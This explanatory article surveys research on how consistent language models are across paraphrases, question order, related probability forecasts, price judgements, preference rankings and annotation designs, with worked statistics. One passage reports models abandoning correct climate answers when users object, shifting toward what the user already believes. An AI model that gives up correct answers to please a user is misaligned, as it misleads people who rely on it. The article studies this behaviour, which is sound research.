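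A paraphrase that changes the meaning is a more serious worry. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic checks on about 8% of pairs, and all 13 models had average accuracy 3 to 6 points lower across the wordings than on the originals, as would be expected if some paraphrases had garbled a number or dropped a condition. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 98%. The share of questions on which a model's original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for about a third of GPT-4.1's small inconsistency on this test, but very little of Llama 3 8B's much larger inconsistency.

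Faulty paraphrases affect some of the published measures more than others. One paraphrase that changes the meaning in a set of eight will rarely change the majority result, but it can easily create a conflict within the set. If 3% of paraphrases change the meaning and they are spread evenly, about 22% of sets of eight will include at least one. The figures for conflicting sets and for accuracy on all wordings therefore probably overstate the inconsistency of strong models. The comparison with the majority is less affected. By that measure, GPT-4.1 still changed its result on 9% to 14% of questions in the factual tests, where people agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of pairs.

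### Earlier questions in the conversation

A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation with each new message, so earlier questions and answers can affect the next answer. Personality questionnaires are convenient for studying this because the order of the questions should not matter. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues had open models rate 71 statements from two standard questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. They presented the statements one at a time in 250 random orders, at temperature zero, and kept the previous exchanges in the prompt.

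Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points for the same question. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The order effect is real, but it is hardly enough to support the researchers' suggestion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. However, they also point out that larger models give more extreme ratings, which leaves less room on the scale for variation and could make these models look steadier than they are.

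Keeping the conversation in the prompt, rather than asking each question in a fresh session, made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much more variable and the four larger ones less so. Perhaps the larger models are better at keeping new answers consistent with earlier ones. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote statements that seem odd for a computer program, such as "Is depressed, blue", but the ratings varied about as much as before.

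Reasoning increased the variation, including in two Claude models. That comparison used a temperature of 0.6, so some of the increase may be run-to-run noise. Reasoning helped on most of the Maryland tests, and the difference may also be due to the type of question. A model can often work out the right answer to a maths problem, but there is no right answer to whether it tends to find fault with others.

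Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a more reassuring result. Jared Moore, Diyi Yang and colleagues asked models 8,000 questions on 300 topics, including paraphrases, related questions and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models such as GPT-4 were fairly consistent, sometimes more so than the human participants. This comparison is valuable because people's answers also shift with wording. The personality experiment has no equivalent, because its human figures describe differences between people rather than how much one person's ratings change when the questions are reordered.

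The models in Moore's Stanford study were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, where people are most likely to want a model's opinion, than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Moore concluded that nobody should ascribe values to the models on the controversial topics. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly warns that the order of the answers or a forced choice can strongly affect the outcome of political surveys of models.

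### When the user disagrees

Users can also change an answer by objecting to it. In the UNESCO and University College London report, 15 models faced repeated objections to correct answers about climate change. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to InternetUA, and about 80% of the reversals came at the first objection.

With this fall in accuracy, a model that started at 90% would still be right on 55% to 59% of the questions. It does not seem, then, that the models abandoned everything they had said, as the headline of IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) could suggest. The drop is still much larger than the few points by which paraphrasing usually moves average accuracy, and the answers shift toward whatever the user already believes.

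Unlike a paraphrase, an objection gives the model some evidence that its answer is wrong. Ideally, models would drop wrong answers when challenged and keep right ones. To test this, researchers need to challenge both right and wrong answers, and compare the results with a neutral request to answer again, since some answers would change anyway. If a model drops right and wrong answers equally easily, the change is no evidence about whether the model or the user was correct. A user who doubts an answer will learn more by asking again in a fresh session, without mentioning the doubt.

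## Do a model's answers to related questions fit together?

Answers to related questions can differ, but they should fit together. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, it should give her a 40% chance of not winning. Researchers can check this before the election, because the two numbers must add up to 100% whoever wins.

That makes coherence a useful test of forecasts, whose right answers may not be known for years. Models already forecast well. In a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant lead (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

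### Betting against incoherent probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes when exactly one of them will occur. If she is willing to trade at those odds, someone can sell her two tickets, each paying $1 if its outcome occurs, for 60 cents and 50 cents. The seller collects $1.10 and later pays out exactly $1.

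The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called probabilities coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. By his theorem, a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when some probability distribution matches all of them. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn the theorem into a measure of incoherence. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price the next day, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. (A small move is less than one standard deviation of the stock's recent daily returns.) The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor can exploit this gap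 by betting on the small fall, on the small rise and against a small move in either direction, with each bet paying $1 if it wins.

| What the stock does | Bet on small fall | Bet on small rise | Bet against small move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Small rise | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Large move | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

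The bettor makes $0.0334 in every case. The total stake is $3, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011 per dollar staked.

The profit per unit staked, 0.0111, also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, because it is the smallest that the largest adjustment can be. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by 0.0111 each closes the gap. The three changes have to add up to 0.0334, so at least one must be 0.0111 or more.

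This holds for any finite set of events. Let p be the stated probabilities and q any coherent set that might replace them. If q were the true probabilities, a stake of b on an event would earn b × (q − p) on average. When the stakes add up to 1 and no adjustment is larger than d, the average profit can't exceed d. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so it can't exceed d either. Andrews and Sarkar use a standard result, the minimax theorem, to prove that the best bets reach this limit:

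largest guaranteed profit per unit staked = smallest possible value, over all coherent q, of the largest |q − p|

### How incoherent are the forecasts?

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as "a small fall" or "anything except a large rise", and asked about each event in a separate session.

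GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average profit of 0.002. On average, its 14 forecasts could be made coherent without changing any of them by more than 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, so at least one of its forecasts would typically have to move by about 20 points. The newer models in the test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, fell in between.

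Accuracy hardly varied, although incoherence varied a hundredfold. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The range is probably narrow mainly because nobody can predict a stock's next-day return very well.

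The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. More capable models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

Questions that linked several events increased incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and then added questions about both at once, such as whether both would rise slightly, the average profit increased by 0.0024. Part of that increase could come from the larger number of questions, but in a separate comparison that kept the number fixed, closely linked events still produced more incoherence than loosely linked ones.

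Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect and could increase incoherence tenfold. A user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and an expression of optimism about the stock had the largest effects, but even a mention of that morning's coffee increased incoherence significantly. The remark about 70% could do this by pulling every answer toward 70%. It would then raise the model's estimate of the probability of a rise in one session and of no rise in another, so the two would no longer add up to 100%.

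Averaging five runs reduced the incoherence only modestly, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were already identical in all five. Most of its incoherence persisted from run to run. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt, however, reduced the incoherence to about the level that rounding would cause.

### Selected checks on news and politics

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a much wider range of topics. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles and generated related questions for ten consistency checks. The simplest checks whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Another uses conditional probabilities. If a party has a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and raises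 taxes must be 20%.

Their measure is also a guaranteed profit, but against a market maker whose prices make errors near 0 and 1 more costly. For an event with stated probability a and its opposite with stated probability b, the profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This comes to 0.010 when a = 0.50 and b = 0.60, and 0.057 when a = 0.89 and b = 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would give 0.05 in both cases, since each pair's sum is 0.10 away from 1. The logarithmic version seems better for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% can change a decision that the difference between 50% and 60% would not. But Andrews and Sarkar's version covers every logical relationship within a set of events at once, so it can catch contradictions that a list of selected checks would miss.

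Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, roughly what a forecaster would lose by giving the two possible winners of an election probabilities that add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the prediction-market questions and 52% of the news questions.

Some checks were much better than others at identifying accurate forecasters. The correlation between a model's violations of the conditional check and its Brier score was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so models that contradicted themselves more on the news questions tended to be slightly more accurate there. A plausible reason for the difference is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything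 always passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. For each question, their program generated related questions, asked GPT-4o mini all of them, and replaced its answers with the nearest coherent set. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. The high correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found might therefore disappear if developers started training models to be coherent. A model could learn to give each of the four ranges of returns a 25% chance and add these up correctly, regardless of how the stock had been performing.

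### Do separate prices agree with direct comparisons?

Software increasingly relies on a model to turn a description of someone's tastes into numbers, such as the most they would pay for a flight. Researchers can check whether these numbers fit together, even though nobody knows the right price. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, treat each response as the sum of three parts:

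response = shared utility + persistent discrepancy + noise

The shared utility is the answer implied by the single list of dollar values, one per item, that best fits all of the model's average answers. If the model's answers are coherent, the persistent discrepancy is zero for every question.

Ford and colleagues' clearest test compares two ways of finding out which of two offers a person would prefer. Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $360. In separate sessions, the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for X and $430 for Y. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y only $70 more, so X is the better deal by $30. In a third session, the user asks how much Y's price would have to change to make the two equally attractive. The answer should be −$30. If the model answers +$20 instead, the discrepancy is

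20 − [(430 − 360) − (400 − 300)] = 50 dollars

and the two methods recommend different flights.

Ford and colleagues ran each question 15 times to rule out noise. If the answers to each of the three questions have a standard deviation of $30, the standard error of each average is 30/√15, or $7.75. The standard error of the discrepancy is √3 times that, or about $13.40. For a discrepancy of $50, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about $24 to $76. This excludes zero, so the discrepancy is persistent.

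Six models each answered 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels. Each question included a short description of the customer, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." The percentages in the table show the typical error, relative to listed prices, that remains after fitting the best possible list of values. The last two columns give results for the 48 comparisons between direct and separate questions.

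| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Persistent discrepancy | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
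| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Two methods count as making opposite choices only if each favours a different offer by more than noise could explain. This happened in at most one comparison in eight. Most discrepancies change only how much better one offer looks, which matters to software that bids or negotiates but not to a user who just wants to know which flight to take.

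Qwen has the fewest persistent discrepancies, probably because its answers vary so much from run to run that 15 runs are too few to separate a discrepancy from noise. Its errors are among the largest in the table, so the low count doesn't show that it is the most coherent model.

The hotel errors are high, but the hotel test is also harder than the flight test. It had only three kinds of room, rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000. Three values had to account for the answers to 23 questions, while for flights, 19 values had to account for 38. With more values per answer, contradictions are less likely to show up as errors.

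The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at any price. Someone with a firm budget of $400 wouldn't pay more than that for any flight, but might still answer a direct comparison as if price didn't matter. A discrepancy would then result from the customer's budget rather than a mistake by the model.

Small errors can also build up. Ford and colleagues took four large changes to a flight or apartment, such as a longer journey, and split them into steps. They compared the sum of each model's valuations of the steps with its valuation of the whole change. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average discrepancy was 5.7% of the price with two steps and 17.1% with 16. Those figures are rough because they come from only four cases, but the direction was the same for all six models.

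### Choices that go round in circles

Choices are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Language models often violate this. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

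On nearly every task they tested, Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than the usual explanation allows. That explanation is that the model has one ranking and noise sometimes reverses a choice. If so, a model that chooses A over B in 60% of runs and B over C in 70% should choose A over C in at least 70%, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than either of the other pairs. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, including on factual tasks such as judging which of two cities is larger. They still broke it when the researchers fixed the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

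Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several coherent rankings. Suppose it ranks three options A, B, C in a third of runs, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each in two-thirds of runs. Its most common answers form a cycle, even though no individual run contradicts itself. The same thing can happen in a group of voters who each rank three candidates consistently.

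Assuming that a model used several rankings often improved predictions of choices the researchers had held back. On city sizes, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use some rankings that placed Denver third among 50 US cities and another, more common one that placed it 41st. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, so language models don't always switch between rankings.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for a mixture of rankings. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse, and read the probability of each choice directly from the scores for the first token. Each model judged 12 sets of violations, giving 60 cases. A single ranking matched the majority choices in 36 cases, but a mixture of rankings could account for the exact probabilities in only 13.

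A mixture of rankings fits less often than a single ranking because the test for a mixture is stricter. Suppose a model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C 55% of the time. The majority choices are transitive, so a single ranking fits them. But no mixture could produce these percentages, because at least 90% of its rankings would have to place A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

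Both experiments are evidence against the idea of one ranking with a little noise, but they suggest different replacements for it. Chawla and colleagues' mixtures often predicted choices better than a single ranking did, but that is easier than matching the probabilities exactly. The idea that a model has several coherent rankings is best understood as a useful approximation to the choices of some models.

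Averaging can hide these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, with violations of care the worst and disloyalty the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

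### Beliefs, evidence and bets

A coherent forecaster should also use Bayes' theorem to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. If a patient has a 20% chance of diabetes and then gets a test result that is twice as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, the probability rises to (0.20 × 2) / (0.20 × 2 + 0.80), or about 33%.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave models part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second probability with the one implied by Bayes' theorem and the model's own earlier answers. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

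These models had to answer with a single character, so they had no room to write out a calculation. Filbry and colleagues also found that models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they don't reason first. Recent reasoning models, however, calculated probabilities exactly in simple cases and stayed accurate over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even where no exact formula exists. But in those tests the prompt supplied the starting probabilities and described how the evidence worked. The models can clearly do the calculation, but it's less clear that they apply it to their own judgements.

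Pal and colleagues then tested whether models act on the probabilities they give. They recorded each model's probabilities for open Metaculus questions, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that puts an event at 30% when the market has it at 50% should bet against the event. No model chose the side that matched its own probability more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and in many versions the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time.

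Learning from the market can't easily explain this. A model might reasonably move from 30% to 40% after seeing that others think 50%, but it should still bet against the event. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain it either, because most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a coin toss. Although the bets were inconsistent with the stated probabilities, they were consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected winnings to a more cautious one, the sides the models chose under the two goals were still correlated at about 85% to 90%.

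The models in this experiment are old, and newer ones that reason before betting may do better. A developer who wants to predict how a model will act should still test its actions directly instead of relying on the probabilities it gives when asked.

### Does a model have a stable belief at all?

A model may have a single underlying belief that each prompt distorts in its own way, or different prompts may produce different judgements with no stable belief behind them. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to real beliefs. Even for people, betting behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes several cases in which the odds someone should offer differ from what they believe, and points out that a person with incoherent beliefs can avoid a sure loss by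 refusing to bet.

Contradictory answers can come from a coherent belief. According to Probability Theory plus Noise, a theory of human judgement, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and misread a fraction d of them. An underlying belief of P then produces an average answer of (1 − 2d)P + d, which is closer to 50% than P is. Suppose someone believes that four horses each have a 25% chance of winning a race. If d is 10%, the average answer for each horse is 30%, and the four add up to 120%. Repeating the questions would never remove the extra 20 points. The average answers for an event and its opposite would still add up to 100%, so the simplest check would not reveal the problem.

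GPT-OSS-120B's answers were almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 events together. This seems to be evidence of a stable belief, but a model that is given all the events at once can also make its numbers add up by arithmetic. The evidence would be stronger if the joint answers stayed the same when the events changed order or the user mentioned a gut feeling.

Whether a model's answers fit together probably depends on the model and the subject. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts fit a single belief with small distortions well, because changes of a fraction of a percentage point are usually enough to make them coherent. The same model's hotel prices fit that description poorly, since even the best list of values is off by 23% of the listed price. Researchers can estimate and correct for a prompt's effect if it distorts a stable belief in a regular way. But if each prompt produces a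 separate judgement, there is no single value to recover, and the result depends partly on which question they ask.

### Are people any more coherent?

People also contradict themselves, often in similar ways. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked four models for sets of related probabilities and combined them in formulas that equal zero when the probabilities are consistent. The results deviated from zero in the same patterns psychologists had found in people. One theory of the human pattern is that people estimate probabilities from a few mental samples and adjust them using prior expectations. Zhu and Griffiths argue that this theory fits the models slightly better than another, Probability Theory plus Noise, though their data don't clearly distinguish the two.

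People's prices and direct comparisons can also disagree. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a gamble with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and the opposite choices in Ford and colleagues' experiment are broadly similar.

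People seem to do better than models on transitivity. Wasson and colleagues cite studies in which human choices, including moral ones, were transitive once the researchers allowed for variation. Ford and colleagues note that human violations occur mostly between options of nearly equal value. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of trials. This can hide small violations that would be visible in probabilities taken directly from a model's scores.

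No experiment has yet put the same questions to both models and customers. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people who have described their own tastes to value the same flights and hotels, one at a time and in pairs. That would show whether the models contradict themselves more than the customers they stand in for, and which of a model's two conflicting answers is closer to what the customer wants.

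## How can inconsistency be measured?

To measure inconsistency, a researcher has to decide which part of the output matters. Two responses can use different words but give the same label, and two sets of labels can disagree about hundreds of tweets but label the same share as offensive. A researcher who will publish that share needs to know how much it varies, while one who will use the individual labels, for example to remove posts, needs to know how many of them change. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend stating in advance which parts of a response count as data and treating the rest, such as the model's explanation of its choice, as notes.

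### Planning the comparisons

The alternative prompts have to ask for the same thing, or different answers won't be evidence of inconsistency. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends keeping the task, material, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring fixed when comparing wordings. A change in the answer format or amount of reasoning needs a separate test, because it could change what the researcher is measuring.

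Camuffo and colleagues asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed. Its answers differed by 69 percentage points between an investor's viewpoint and an environmental activist's, and by 85 between a founder's and the activist's. These are the largest effects reported, but they are weak evidence of inconsistency because a founder and an activist could reasonably disagree. Rewording the investor's question is a fairer test, and answers to the version with rearranged clauses still differed from answers to the other wordings by 8 to 28 points.

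Researchers should choose the alternatives before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep trying prompts until one gives the answer they hoped for.

Every item should go through every design several times, so that the researcher can compare designs on the same items and see how much of each difference is run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompt changes, has only one run for each wording of each question, so its estimate of the effect of wording includes any run-to-run noise.

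With such data, the researcher can split the variance of an average score into parts. For N items, D designs and R runs of each combination, a simplified version of Messing's formula is:

variance = V(item)/N + V(design)/D + V(item × design)/(N × D) + V(run)/(N × D × R)

V(item) is the variance between items, and V(design) is the variance between the average results of different designs. V(item × design) is the variance that arises when a design changes the answers to some items more than others. Adding runs shrinks only the last of the four terms, and adding items does not reduce V(design)/D. A small pilot study is enough to estimate the four variances and work out whether adding items, designs or runs would help most.

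How much each source contributes to the variance depends on the task. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Compared with using one prompt and one judge, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and running each combination eight times would cost 120 times as much as the one-prompt, one-judge design and reduce the error by only another 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions would reduce the error most.

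### A worked example with 3,000 tweets

The tweet experiment by Reiter and colleagues follows this plan almost exactly. It ran each of seven models three times with each of 12 designs, producing about 756,000 labels for offensive language and as many for hate speech. The table gives the average kappa for each model. The last two columns use the modal label from each set of three runs.

| Model | Runs of one design | Different designs | Human majority |
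|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Median over all comparisons | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Every model agreed most with its own repeated runs and least with people. Llama 4 gave the most consistent answers across repeated runs, but it came fifth in agreement with the human majority. A researcher who chose a model by how consistently it answered one repeated prompt would have picked Llama 4 over GPT-5.4, which did better on both of the other comparisons.

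Kappa doesn't show how much a published percentage would change. To find out, Reiter and colleagues calculated the share of offensive tweets for each of the 252 combinations of model, design and run, and treated it as a sum:

share = overall average + model + design + (model × design) + run

The model × design term is needed because the same design change can shift two models' answers in opposite directions. For instance, showing tweets in batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

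The next table adds the sources of uncertainty one at a time. The half-width is the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval.

| Source added | Its standard deviation | Half-width so far | Design effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 1 |
| Runs | 0.36 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 points | 11.1 points | 57.7 |
| Model | 3.25 points | 12.8 points | 76.7 |

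Because variances add up and standard deviations don't, the total standard deviation is √(0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25²), or 6.5 points. The half-width is 1.96 times that, or 12.8 points. The choice of model seems to matter little here only because it was added last. If the researchers had added it before the task design, it would have raised the half-width from 1.6 to 6.6 points.

The design effect, a term from survey research, is the total variance divided by the variance from sampling alone. A value of 76.7 means that the 3,000 tweets give an estimate only as precise as 39 tweets would if sampling were the only source of error. The value depends on the sample size as well as the models. With 300 tweets, sampling error would be larger and the differences between designs about the same, so the design effect would fall below 9. A very high value mainly shows that labelling more tweets in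 the same way would waste money.

For hate speech, the final half-width was 17.7 points and the design effect was 110.6. The choice of model was the largest source of variation. GPT-5.4 labelled 19% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with 40% for GPT-4o mini.

The 12.8-point half-width shows how far the result might move if another team picked one of these models and designs at random, but it leaves out any error they all share. It is also too wide for the better models. Batching lowered the share of tweets that Llama 3.1 8B labelled offensive by 20 points, but lowered it by no more than 6 for any other model. If the effects of the different choices simply add up, Llama alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variance between designs. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, or a half-width of 3, which is much smaller than 11 points but still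 twice the sampling error.

Averaging over designs would help far more than averaging over runs. Based on the figures in the table, 12 runs of one design with one model give a half-width of 11.1 points, while one run of each of 12 designs gives 3.5 points for about the same amount of computation.

### Are models more sensitive than people?

Human labels also depend on how researchers present the task. Reiter and colleagues compared their results with 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, which an earlier study had collected with five versions of a questionnaire. The standard deviation between versions was 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. For the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points (1.4 and 1.9 times as high) across the six designs that, like the questionnaires, did not ask for confidence.

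They also compare the models' design effects of 76.7 and 110.6 with values of 13 to 15 for people. This comparison is less fair, because the models' figures include both the designs that asked for confidence and switching from one model to another.

Even the ratios of 1.4 and 1.9 are weak evidence that models are more sensitive, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is very imprecise. If the values follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The two sets of designs also differed.

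The effects ran in opposite directions for people and models. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points. Asking models about both, with offensive language first, raised the share they called offensive by 2.7 points. A pilot study with human labellers may therefore show that a question is ambiguous, but researchers can't use it to predict how a model will respond to a change in the design.

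### Can stated confidence replace the comparison?

Half of the 12 designs asked the model how confident it was in each label, from 0 to 100%. If low confidence identified the labels that another design would change, researchers would not need to test several designs. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence can't identify these labels, but their results are mixed.

The model's stated confidence best matched how often its labels agreed across designs, with a typical gap of 5 to 6 percentage points. The gap was 7 to 10 points for agreement with another run of the same design, and 11 to 16 for agreement with the human majority. Confidence also helped to identify unstable labels. Given one tweet whose label changed between designs and one whose label did not, the model had been less confident about the first in roughly 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and category, compared with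 50% expected by chance.

Confidence scores don't show how far the overall share of offensive tweets will move. Suppose a model is unsure about 300 of the 3,000 tweets. With the same confidence scores, a new design could change 150 labels in each direction and leave the share as it was, or change all 300 to "offensive" and raise the share by 10 points.

Confidence scores also depend on the design. Batching lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, and asking the model for its confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points. Confidence scores are useful for choosing which tweets a person should check, but researchers who want to publish the percentage of tweets that are offensive still have to compare designs.

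### What simpler measures miss

The share of runs that give the most common answer is easy to calculate and explain. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 recent models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, whether patients are responsible for their own illness. Over ten runs, the median share was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Completely random answers on the five-point scale would give an average share of about 38% over ten runs, because the most common answer is whichever one happens to come up most often. The 20% chance level that the paper uses for comparison is therefore too low.

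The modal share also doesn't reflect what the other answers were. If six of ten answers are "yes", the modal share is 60% whether the other four are "definitely yes" or "definitely no".

Exact-match agreement is the percentage of items on which two sets of labels are the same. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, averages it over all pairs of 20 equivalent prompts. Unlike kappa, it makes no correction for agreement by chance, which can mislead when tasks differ. One of Liu's tasks was to sort questions into six categories, and the other was to rate political claims on a six-step scale of truth. For graded labels, the formula gives partial credit for near misses:

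agreement on one item = 1 − (distance between the two grades) / (largest possible distance)

Two sets of random, evenly spread labels would score 0.17 on the six categories but 0.61 on the six grades. Liu's conclusion that the rating of claims was steadier could therefore be a result of the scoring alone.

Kappa avoids this problem but needs many different items. Camuffo and colleagues asked six language models to compare the same two business models 20 times each, and reported an average kappa of 0.03 between models. Even two models with identical probabilities would be expected to score near zero, because nothing connects the seventh run of one with the seventh run of the other. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that kappa isn't strictly suited to this case. The raw shares are more useful here, because they show that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first business model every time,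 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in 15% of runs.

For free text, researchers often use similarity scores. One of them, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. "The site is safe" and "The site is not safe" score 0.8, while "The site is safe" and "Yes, you can trust it" score 0. The index can therefore rate two contradictory answers as more consistent than two answers that agree.

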